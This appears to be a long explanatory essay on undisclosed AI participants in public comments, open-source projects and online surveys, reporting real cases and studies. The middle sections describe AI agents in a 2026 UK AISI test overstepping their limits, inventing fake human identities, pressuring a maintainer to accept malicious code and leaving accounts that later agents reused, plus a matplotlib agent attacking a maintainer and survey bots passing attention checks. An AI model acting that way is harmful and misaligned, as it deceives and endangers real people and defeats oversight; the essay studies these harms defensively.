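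A paid firm generated the emails, and several people whose names were on them deny having sent them. Nobody has established how many others would also deny it, whether AI wrote any of the text, or who paid for the campaign. Klink, who would not say who paid, is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. That connection is a reason to ask whether the gas company paid, but it doesn't prove that it did.

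### The Bay Area and North Carolina

The evidence is much firmer for a smaller campaign further north than for the 20,000 emails in the south. The Bay Area Air District, which covers the San Francisco area, has been considering when to enforce a rule that would gradually replace gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The Bay Area Council, a business association, organised a group called the Common Sense Coalition, which used a platform called Speak4 to send the district at least 85 emails about its pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not agreed to the letters sent in their names. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* quotes one of them, Anthony Clewis, as saying "This was forged". Speak4 also advertises AI features, but it is again unclear whether AI wrote the letters.

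District staff recommended in spring 2026 that the board delay the water heater rule by a year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) uses lobbying disclosures to show that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for. The payment probably did not fund the disowned letters, because Takemura had already reported on them in March and dates the emails to 2025. It may have supported later lobbying on the same rules, or something else.

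The pipeline company Williams wanted local support for laying 24 miles of new gas pipe in North Carolina. In 2025, Forsyth County's commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical emails in favour. Commissioner Dan Besse became suspicious when he opened one from "sexdemon@mocospace.com", according to E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*. When two commissioners wrote back to constituents, they learned that the constituents had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them.

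Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025) traces this campaign to CiviClick as well. It relays the explanation that people sent the emails themselves through a "landing page", a web page where each could check a draft first. But Mike Atchie, who works on community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that people had opted in based on their general support for energy infrastructure. When pressed, he did not confirm that each sender had agreed to the specific message. Identical wording also makes AI authorship less likely, since varied wording is one of the main benefits of an AI message generator.

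Ohio officials have also received apparently fake comments against clean energy, and SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that regulators there have done little about them. In California, 22 state and local elected officials asked the Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate the two campaigns. No formal investigation of the South Coast case had begun when Takemura wrote in March 2026, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since. The district's own inquiry now focuses on preventing a repeat, possibly by requiring human verification of every submission.

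### AI authorship, borrowed names and hidden sponsors

"AI comments" is now the usual name for all of these cases, but it combines three different wrongs. An AI system may have written the text, someone may have used a person's name without consent, or a paying sponsor may not have disclosed its role. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, used more careful wording in the title of its recommendations, which distinguishes "Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments". GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) discusses a bill based on those recommendations.

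| Case | Did AI write the text? | Names without consent | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Mostly templates | Millions | Broadband companies, through hired firms |
| Idaho Medicaid, 2019 | Yes | None known; some invented speakers | Weiss, who identified himself afterwards |
| South Coast, 2025 | Unproven; the firm denies it | Three people told the district, four told the Sierra Club | Unknown client of Klink |
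| Forsyth County, 2025 | Unproven | Constituents of two commissioners | Williams |
| Bay Area, 2025–26 | Unproven | At least ten | Bay Area Council |

Only the Idaho test clearly involved undisclosed AI participants. The other cases may have involved them too, but those cases would be serious even if people had written all the comments.

Signing a letter with a real person's name without their consent does the most direct damage. The letter is not evidence of anyone's opinion, and it attributes a view to someone who may hold the opposite one. In 2017, lead generators did this millions of times with crude software.

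AI authorship matters mainly because it makes organized letter campaigns harder to recognize. When thousands of letters share their wording, officials can see that they come from one campaign and treat them as one argument with many signatures. Jensen notes that current chatbots can produce 10,000 different comments in a couple of minutes. When the letters all differ, an official may assume that each writer decided independently to write.

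A hidden sponsor can mislead officials even when every letter is genuine. Even if all 20,000 people in the South Coast case meant what their emails said, they were at most about 4% of the more than half a million people CiviClick had approached with a one-sided appeal, and a smaller share if some wrote in both rounds. The emails don't show what the rest thought. Board members who had known this would have had good reason to interpret the total differently.

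### AI help for people with little time or English

The people most affected by a rule are often poorly equipped to comment on it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* of a panel on technology and rulemaking notes that an average American may not be able to engage as effectively as a corporation or an advocacy group with experience and staff. A language model can explain a long proposal in plain words, translate it, and turn rough notes in Spanish or Vietnamese into a clear letter in English. CiviClick describes its AI in similar terms. The platform asks users how a tax increase, for example, would affect their household budget, then writes an email from their answers.

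This is a good defence of AI-written text, because a user who supplies the opinion and the facts is still the author in the sense that matters, and the agency may get information it would otherwise have missed. But it doesn't justify sending letters that the supposed writer has never seen. General support for energy infrastructure, as in Atchie's account, isn't consent to a particular email about a particular pipeline. Users also need to check what the model adds. Weiss's model invented a social worker's career because it had learned from comments in which people described their careers, and a drafting tool could add a similar invented detail to a real person's letter.

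A tool run by a campaign is also limited because the client is paying for letters on one side. Someone undecided about heat pumps would get more honest help from an ordinary chatbot.

Christopher Cabaldon, the California state senator behind SB 1159, which would let agencies disregard AI-generated feedback, raises a different objection in Planning Magazine. He argues that the effort of commenting shows officials what people really care about, and that AI could reduce that effort to zero. But effort was never a fair measure, because spending an evening on a letter is much harder for a parent who works night shifts than for a lobbyist who writes letters for a living.

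Cabaldon is right, however, that officials lose information when commenting takes almost no effort. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that takes a person's objection to housing projects once and submits it against every project under review. The person is real and has consented, but planners across the country would be counting the same opinion many times. An agency that wants to know how common a view is would do better to survey a random sample of residents than to count emails.

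## AI agents that pose as people without being told to

In most of the cases so far, such as the Kenyan tweets, the operator decided to mislead others. But an operator can give an agent a goal without specifying the method, and the agent may invent a human identity because it needs someone's trust to achieve the goal. The operator may also never say whether the agent should disclose that it is an AI, so an agent with an ordinary username passes for a person by default.

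The operator's intention affects how undisclosed AI participation can be prevented. An operator who orders a false identity has to be stopped or deterred, but one who never thought about disclosure could fix the problem by adding one line to the agent's instructions. An agent that adopts a false identity on its own is harder to deal with, because its operator may not find out until the people it misled complain.

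### The July 2026 test

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for risks. In July 2026 it set several models a "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people and organisations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

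In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and began looking for software that the practice network might download. It chose an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the project's developers had no connection to the test. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then submitted a malicious change and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

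An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, but the agent kept defending it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent called the problems an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again. Constantin quotes the agent telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

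Some of the accounts outlasted the run that created them. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. This was a small, accidental version of the coordination that researchers expect from AI swarms.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. UK AISI describes the deception as "a by-product of pursuing the task", but accepts that its set-up partly enabled what happened. In some runs, faulty instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution, which made the challenge very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

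Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, though not all nine involved posing as a person. According to XenoSpectrum, in six of the eight less serious runs the model repeatedly guessed a password for the institute's own test computer. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's use of fake accounts "a severe form of dishonesty".

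### Whether the agent took its targets for real people

Whether "dishonesty" is the right word is debatable. During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", apparently meaning characters that the testers had made up. If it thought the maintainer was one of these characters, its fake accounts were closer to a bluff in a game, although the maintainer was just as misled.

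In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) investigated this by replaying the incident. When a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, software condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took such a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

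Once Mythos 5 had about four notes, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 notes, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs where it only made preparations. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", since the clearly invalid arguments they found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. In one replay, the model noted that it was about to post where a real user was active, then wrote that "this is presumably staged" and continued. It also often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project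 contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 used this mistake to justify approaching a real person under false human identities.

A less dramatic reading is that the model may have followed its existing plan when faced with contradictory text, since the notes sat in a summary of an attack already under way. The researchers acknowledge that operators normally put limits in the instructions themselves. XenoSpectrum summarised the findings as showing that recognising harm early reduced attacks but that attacks almost never stopped once begun, which also fits this reading. The model's answer to a direct question also doesn't prove what it had assumed while working. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured whatever reasoning lets a model finish its task, but they call their evidence for this indirect because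 they lacked information about the training.

Whichever reading is right, telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real did not change its behavior, while forbidding the attack mostly prevented it. An operator who wants an agent to disclose that it is an AI should probably tell it to, rather than rely on it to work out that real people are reading. This is an extrapolation, because the replays involved attacks rather than disclosure.

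Of the ten models the researchers classified in these replays, those that stopped attacking the maintainer typically didn't undo what they had already done. An agent can stop a deception without correcting it, so the person it deceived may go on believing that the invented contributor is real.

### How newer models behaved

To find out whether Mythos 5 was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a chance to attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's later models tried it far less often, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The rate was also zero for the older GPT-5.5.

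These rates can understate how often a model posed as someone. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver the code. Most of its runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it could handle, so it might have gone further with a higher limit.

It is unclear why the later Anthropic models improved. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic gives better training as a possible cause, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 suggested that its conduct might be being tested in only 2% of the runs analysed for this, and the newer Anthropic models suggested it much more often. UK AISI's caution seems right, because a model that is honest when it suspects a test may be less honest in an ordinary forum thread, where it has little reason to suspect one.

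In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have been willing to deceive the maintainers only because it thought they were fictional. But Mythos 5 made similar statements about a real person, so a model's belief that nobody real is involved does little to protect the people it meets.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes simulated runs in which the model created fake identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to such behaviour, the model asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and in 44% of runs it treated this as consent.

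Operators commonly use automatic replies of this kind to let an agent work unattended, and may therefore approve a plan to deceive people without seeing the agent's question. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the model acted against outsiders in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50.

### Agents among volunteers

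Open-source projects are exposed to this kind of conduct because they accept work from strangers and often rely on unpaid reviewers. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, an agent built with the OpenClaw framework, submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. A maintainer rejected it. Anthropic reports that the agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision.

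Anthropic calls the agent autonomous, which leaves open who ran it, what its instructions were and whether it had told the project that it was an AI. If it had, it was not an undisclosed AI participant. With disclosure, the maintainer would have known he was dealing with an AI, but the attack would still have been unpleasant and put pressure on him, because a person named in a hostile article has to worry about who reads it.

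In both the matplotlib dispute and the UK AISI incident, a human reviewer refused the code. In the UK AISI incident, a member of the public who distrusted the code had also opened it in an isolated environment designed for suspicious code. UK AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

Code review also checks the code, not the contributor, so a sound correction from an invented person would probably pass. The invented identity matters more once it has a reputation. In the simulations by Souly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra sometimes submitted harmless contributions before a malicious one. A contributor with a record of useful work may also get a say in decisions that testing can't settle, such as which features to drop. The same would be true on Wikipedia, where editors resolve disputes by discussion. An agent that corrects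 punctuation there under a human name does little damage, but one that argues about an article's content is taking part in deliberation.

### Who is responsible when nobody chose the deception

The Record noted in its report on the UK AISI incident that cases like this had raised questions about liability. The operator, the model's developer and the platform could all plausibly be held liable.

The operator picks the agent's goal, gives it tools and decides whether anyone watches it. Only the operator can tell people in advance that an agent is coming. In the July test, the agent opened the fake accounts itself, but UK AISI was still the operator because it had set the goal and allowed internet access. The agents had no specific instruction to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into doing something). UK AISI explains that it had not been clear that models trained to behave well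 needed that instruction. This was a reasonable excuse in July 2026, but it is much weaker for anyone who has set up an agent since the institute published its findings.

The best argument for holding the developer responsible is that operators don't expect to have to forbid impersonation, just as an employer who sends an assistant to collect a signature doesn't expect to have to forbid forgery. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5.1 almost never did what Mythos 5 did in most runs, so the choice of model made a large difference, even if awareness of the test explains part of it. Operators can't retrain the model, and most have far less expertise than UK AISI, which did not foresee the problem either.

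The safeguards that UK AISI had switched off were filters that block hacking. They would presumably let through an agent that invents a person to get an honest correction accepted or to win an argument on a forum, so their absence is a weak defence for the developer. A developer has a better defence when the operator has misinformed the model. In four other incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that then treats outsiders as fictional has made a more understandable mistake, at least until it sees evidence to the contrary.

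The argument for holding the platform responsible is that it may be the only party able to act. An operator can be anonymous or unaware of what its agent is doing, and a developer can't see how a downloaded model is used. GitHub worked with UK AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with. But GitHub didn't set the agent's goal or train the model, and the agent broke GitHub's terms of service. Once a platform knows about fake accounts, it seems fair to expect it to remove them and warn people, but unfair to blame it for the agent's lie.

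The operator should be responsible for correcting a deception even if it didn't choose it, because it is the party most likely to have a record of what the agent wrote and to whom. An operator that learns its agent has been posing as a person and says nothing is choosing to conceal it. UK AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, informed GitHub, and then disclosed it publicly on 4 August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring.

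## AI systems that answer surveys and experiments as if they were people

An agency that distrusts the emails it receives can survey a random sample of residents instead, but this only helps if the residents answer the survey themselves. Some answers to online surveys and experiments now come from AI systems. The person using the AI is most likely a registered participant who wants the fee for a study without doing the work.

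### Why a false answer does damage

Psychologists, economists and pollsters recruit many participants through platforms such as Prolific, CloudResearch and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). A researcher posts a study, registered participants complete it on their own devices, and the researcher approves or rejects each submission for payment. *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities* (Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) reports that participants often receive a fixed amount based on the study's expected length, typically $6–12 an hour. People who hurry earn more per hour, so researchers had trouble with careless answers long before language models.

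Researchers use opinion surveys to learn what people think, so an answer written by an AI isn't useful to them, whereas a comment to a regulator can be useful even if an AI wrote it. Politicians also use polls to judge what voters want, and voters use them to judge how common their own views are.

AI answers can also push results in a particular direction. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) had an AI respondent take part in a well-known experiment about whether the United States should attack another country. Among people in an earlier replication, 50% supported a strike if the country was not a democracy and 41% if it was, a gap of 9 points. The AI's gap was 34 points. The AI also correctly guessed the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and Westwood infers that it answered to support that hypothesis.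 The model may instead have learned the published finding in training, but either way the experiment would seem to confirm the theory more strongly than people's answers do.

Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that openly AI-generated survey samples exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Hidden AI answers of the same kind would make a society look more divided between groups, and more uniform within them, than it is.

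### From help with wording to a whole study

In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the term "LLM pollution" for the presence of large language models in studies meant to measure human responses. They distinguish three forms.

In partial mediation, a participant uses a model for part of the task. One person might have it translate the instructions, while another pastes in a question about their political views and submits the reply. Only the second person's answer comes from the AI, but a researcher usually can't tell the two cases apart. Using AI to polish an answer can also matter if the wording is part of what the researcher is studying. Janet Xu, who has surveyed Prolific participants about their use of AI, gives the example of a workplace diversity survey. As Stanford Graduate School of Business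 reports, she worries that smoother, kinder AI phrasing could lead an employer to conclude that discrimination isn't a problem.

In full delegation, an AI agent completes the whole study as an undisclosed participant. The human participant starts a tool such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which reads the consent form, clicks through the pages and fills in the answers.

Spillover can occur even when no AI takes part in the study. Someone playing a game about trust may cooperate less because they wrongly suspect that their partner is an AI. The researcher then records distrust of machines as low trust between people.

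In one Prolific pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. An earlier version of their paper reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions, which is a stronger claim than the pilot supports, because people also copy text for innocent reasons. The later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, gives the figure as copying and pasting. Some answers were unmistakably from AI, such as one that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

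### What an AI respondent can do

Westwood tested whether the usual quality checks would stop full delegation. He built a program around OpenAI's o4-mini model, gave it a new persona for each run (age, sex, race, education, income, state and party), and had it store its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them.

He then gave the program 20 attention checks, questions that catch people who aren't reading, for instance by telling them to pick a particular option. He ran each check 300 times, and the program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When told to type one number if it was human and another if it was an AI, it typed the number for a human every time.

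This shows that a passed attention check no longer proves that a person answered the survey, but not that the program could earn money on a real panel. To save time, Westwood collected the answers directly from the model instead of having the program fill in live survey pages, though he separately demonstrated that it could. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent on a managed panel would also need a credible account and a history that raised no suspicion over many studies. They are right that completing a survey from a link is much easier.

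In their letter, Gordon, Rothschild and their co-authors go too far when they say that nobody can validate Westwood's central claims because he withheld his code. According to his draft, he published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that submit them to a survey site. Gordon works at Prolific and Rothschild used to advise it, and both declare these ties.

Whether a model answers as if it were a person also depends heavily on what the operator tells it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on surveys. The agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer questions meant for people. Westwood, by contrast, had instructed his program to respond as a human.

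### How few false answers change a close poll

If 1,600 people answer a poll and 816 choose candidate A while 784 choose candidate B, A leads by 51% to 49%. Adding 33 false respondents who all choose B would put B ahead by 817 to 816, even though they make up only 2% of the enlarged sample.

More generally, if A truly leads B by *d* and a share *f* of all answers is false and favours B, the poll shows A leading by (1 − *f*)*d* − *f*. The lead disappears when *f* = *d*/(1 + *d*), which is about 2% for a two-point lead and 9% for a ten-point lead.

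Westwood did a similar calculation with seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have moved the new result outside the margin of error.

Chance alone can also change the leader in a single close poll. With a true lead of two points, an honest random sample of 1,600 will show the wrong candidate ahead about one time in five. False answers are a greater danger to averages of many polls, because chance errors tend to cancel out while false answers with a shared aim do not. In Westwood's simulation of ten polls, fewer than 30 false answers in each of five polls made a narrow lead look like a tie. Most issues also have few polls to average, so one bad result can shape the news coverage.

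All of this assumes that false respondents share an aim, but participants who only want the fee have no reason to coordinate. When given no political instructions, Westwood's program chose the Democrat over the Republican for 2028 by 18 points. Respondents like that would have to make up about 10% of a sample to erase a two-point Republican lead, and at 1% they would reduce it by 0.2 points.

A coordinated campaign would also have to get its accounts into the poll. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prolific has about 102,000 active participants in the United States. If a poll drew 1,600 of them at random, an operator would need roughly 2,100 accounts to expect 33 to be selected. This is only a rough estimate, because panels don't always recruit at random, but getting that many accounts onto the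 panel is far harder than writing 33 sets of answers.

### How common AI answers are

Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and looked for AI agents among them with an automated check that Prolific had developed. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for agents with a series of test questions that distinguished three AI agents from people they had verified as human.

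Other researchers measured people's use of chatbots. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, recorded their typing and pasting, and used those records to judge who had used AI to answer an open question. Sehgal and colleagues had much better evidence because they obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the times of the conversations to 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

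| Source | What was counted | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Respondents flagged as agents | 11–16% | At most 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, preprint figures | Respondents who failed AI tests | 40% | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants with a suspected AI-written answer | Over 80% | Under 10% on Prolific |
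| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | – | 1.0% on Prolific |

MTurk performs poorly every time, but even there the problem may not be AI agents. The respondents Gordon and colleagues flagged gave poor, inconsistent answers, more like those of old scripted bots than those of language models. People can also look like bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, into MTurk accounts with a record of bad data. When shown pictures of things such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents used the Indian English name. Video interviews confirmed that real people were behind such accounts, posing as Americans to get paid.

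AI agents probably make up a few percent of Prolific participants at most, but the exact figure is uncertain. In the preprint by Zhang and colleagues, 2.4% of people tested in person also failed the AI tests. If honest people online fail at the same rate, the 6% failure rate on Prolific implies that a little under 4% of participants there were AI. The true share is lower if people at home are more careless than those tested in person, and higher if some agents pass the tests.

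The estimate of at most 1% has the opposite weakness. Prolific funded the work, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't examine the company's tool. In testing, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That result is still consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 2.4%, so the few responses flagged on most platforms could all have come from people. More importantly, the test gives little evidence of whether the tool would catch agents built to avoid detection.

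The 1% that Sehgal and colleagues found is a share of submissions, and AI use varied widely between participants. Of the 408 participants, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. Westwood cites a much higher figure from a 2024 survey by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, in which 34.3% of Prolific respondents said they used AI for open-ended questions. That figure is higher partly because the survey counted people rather than submissions and asked about the type of question for which people are most likely to use AI.

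Sehgal and colleagues had only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the people who shared them also used another AI service more than once a month, so the true rate for this group could be well above 1%. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it for studies more than the average participant does. The histories can't show how many studies an independent agent completed. They are still the strongest evidence so far that routine chatbot help hasn't overwhelmed Prolific, and they show no increase in such help over more than three years.

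Researchers have paid less attention to interviews and group discussions. Xu and Malkin mention work by Stafford and colleagues, who judged from similarities in the text that about 21% of focus group participants might have used a language model. Similar wording is weak evidence on its own, since people answering the same question often say similar things.

### Defences and their cost to honest participants

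The simplest remedy is to ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific participants and detected no AI use among them, but the rate without the request was already under 10%, so chance could explain much of the difference. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which a participant used ChatGPT despite a visible prohibition, and researchers paid for all 60. Rilla and colleagues warn that such reminders can backfire by making honest participants suspect that others are using AI, which is how spillover begins.

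A second type of remedy puts obstacles or tests in the survey itself, such as blocking copy and paste, recording keystrokes or setting tasks that AI systems find hard. Panizza and colleagues instead propose tasks on which people make characteristic reasoning mistakes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents. Westwood thinks models can handle video checks easily. Both could be right, since the agents and the checks differed.

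These tests can shut out real people. Westwood warns that harder puzzles would exclude people with less education and people answering in a second language, whose opinions are already hard to capture in polls. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on MTurk, AI use fell but data quality got worse.

Even a fairly accurate test can exclude more honest people than AI agents when agents are rare. If 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents and 2.4% of the others fail by mistake, a researcher who excludes everyone who fails will lose about 24 people to catch at most 10 agents. A mistaken rejection can also keep someone out of later studies. Xu and Malkin, for example, admitted only participants with an approval rate above 98%, so two mistaken rejections in 100 submissions would disqualify someone from a study like theirs.

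Checking identity when people join a panel prevents some of this. CloudResearch requires a government document and a matching selfie on its Connect platform. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes "bank-grade ID verification" and a check for agents introduced in February 2026, and promises researchers double their money back for any agent it detects. These are the companies' own accounts, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* notes that nobody has independently validated such measures against determined attackers. An identity check also can't guarantee that the person who passed it answers the questions. Participants have to give a company their documents before answering questions about subjects such as their health or drug use, and some will reasonably decline.

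A few people account for most of the AI use on Prolific, so it makes sense to judge participants on their record across many studies. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate Sehgal and colleagues measured would have been 0.4% instead of 1.0%. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, propose that researchers first run a short study with a broad group and then invite back only those who gave good answers. This takes longer and favours practised, attentive people, who may differ from the public in the opinions a pollster wants to measure.

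*Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center compared attention checks, an automated screening service and matching against voter records in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 US adults. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, concludes that removing bogus respondents generally improved the data but that no single method reliably solved the problem. The survey predates most of today's AI agents, so the screening probably removed mostly people.

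For research that needs the most certainty, Westwood suggests returning to face-to-face interviews or to samples drawn from lists of postal addresses, where an operator can't sign up an account. Gordon calls a return to in-person research "extremely regressive", because its samples are usually less diverse. Postal samples avoid part of that problem, since anyone with an address can receive an invitation, but they are slow and too expensive for many small studies.

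## How undisclosed AI participants damage deliberation

A false answer damages a survey by distorting a count, but an undisclosed AI participant can damage a discussion in more ways because people respond to one another. It can make one opinion look like many, present experiences nobody had as evidence, draw people into an exchange in which only they can change their minds, and leave them suspicious of everyone else. Each of these harms needs its own argument, because an objection to one may not apply to the others.

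### One opinion counted many times

Few readers of a long thread check every claim in it, so they rely partly on how many people hold each view. Planted accounts corrupt that evidence, for these reasons:

1. Other people's opinions are evidence on a question that a reader can't settle alone.
2. A further opinion adds evidence only if it is at least partly independent of those already counted.
3. An operator's accounts agree because the operator decided beforehand what they would support.
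4. Readers take the accounts for separate people who each reached a view.

It follows that readers become more confident than the evidence warrants.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates the second premise with a logic exam. A student who can't solve a problem looks at the papers of three equally good neighbours. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have another. The student has reason to side with Beth and Chad, unless the student saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case Chad's answer seems to add nothing. Barnett's rule is that if someone could have predicted with certainty that any number of thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts only as much as one thinker's belief. Anyone who had read the operator's instructions could have predicted what every planted account would support, so by this rule the accounts' agreement counts only as much as one account's view.

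Suppose each honest opinion is right 60% of the time. An honest person then supports a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each supporter therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each opponent divides them by 1.5. If a reader starts with even odds and finds 12 speakers in favour and 8 against, the four extra supporters raise the odds to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the reader should be about 84% confident in the claim.

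If one operator runs 6 of the 12 supporting accounts, 6 honest supporters remain against 8 opponents. The odds that the claim is true fall to 1.5⁻², or 0.44 to 1, which is a confidence of only about 31%. The operator's six accounts made the claim look well supported even though most of the honest speakers opposed it.

Readers rarely know which accounts are planted, and this uncertainty reduces honest people's influence. Suppose a reader thinks any given account has a 0.3 probability of being a planted supporter. A supporting post then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 if the claim is true, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 if it is false. An honest supporter therefore multiplies the reader's odds that the claim is true by 0.72 / 0.58, or about 1.24, instead of 1.5. Each opponent still shifts the odds by the full factor of 1.5 because this reader expects no planted opponents, so it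 would take 15 supporters to balance 8 opponents.

| What the reader believes about the 12 supporters and 8 opponents | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All 20 are honest and independent | 84% |
| Six supporters are plants, and the operator's choice of side reveals nothing about the truth | 31% |
| Six supporters are plants, but the operator is sincere and as reliable as anyone else | 40% |
| Any account may be a planted supporter, with probability 0.3 | 34% |
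| Any account may be a plant, with probability 0.15 for each side | 76% |

The 34% applies even if all 20 speakers are honest. An operator could exploit this by planting clumsy supporters of a view the operator opposes and letting people catch them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure because it also spreads confusion.

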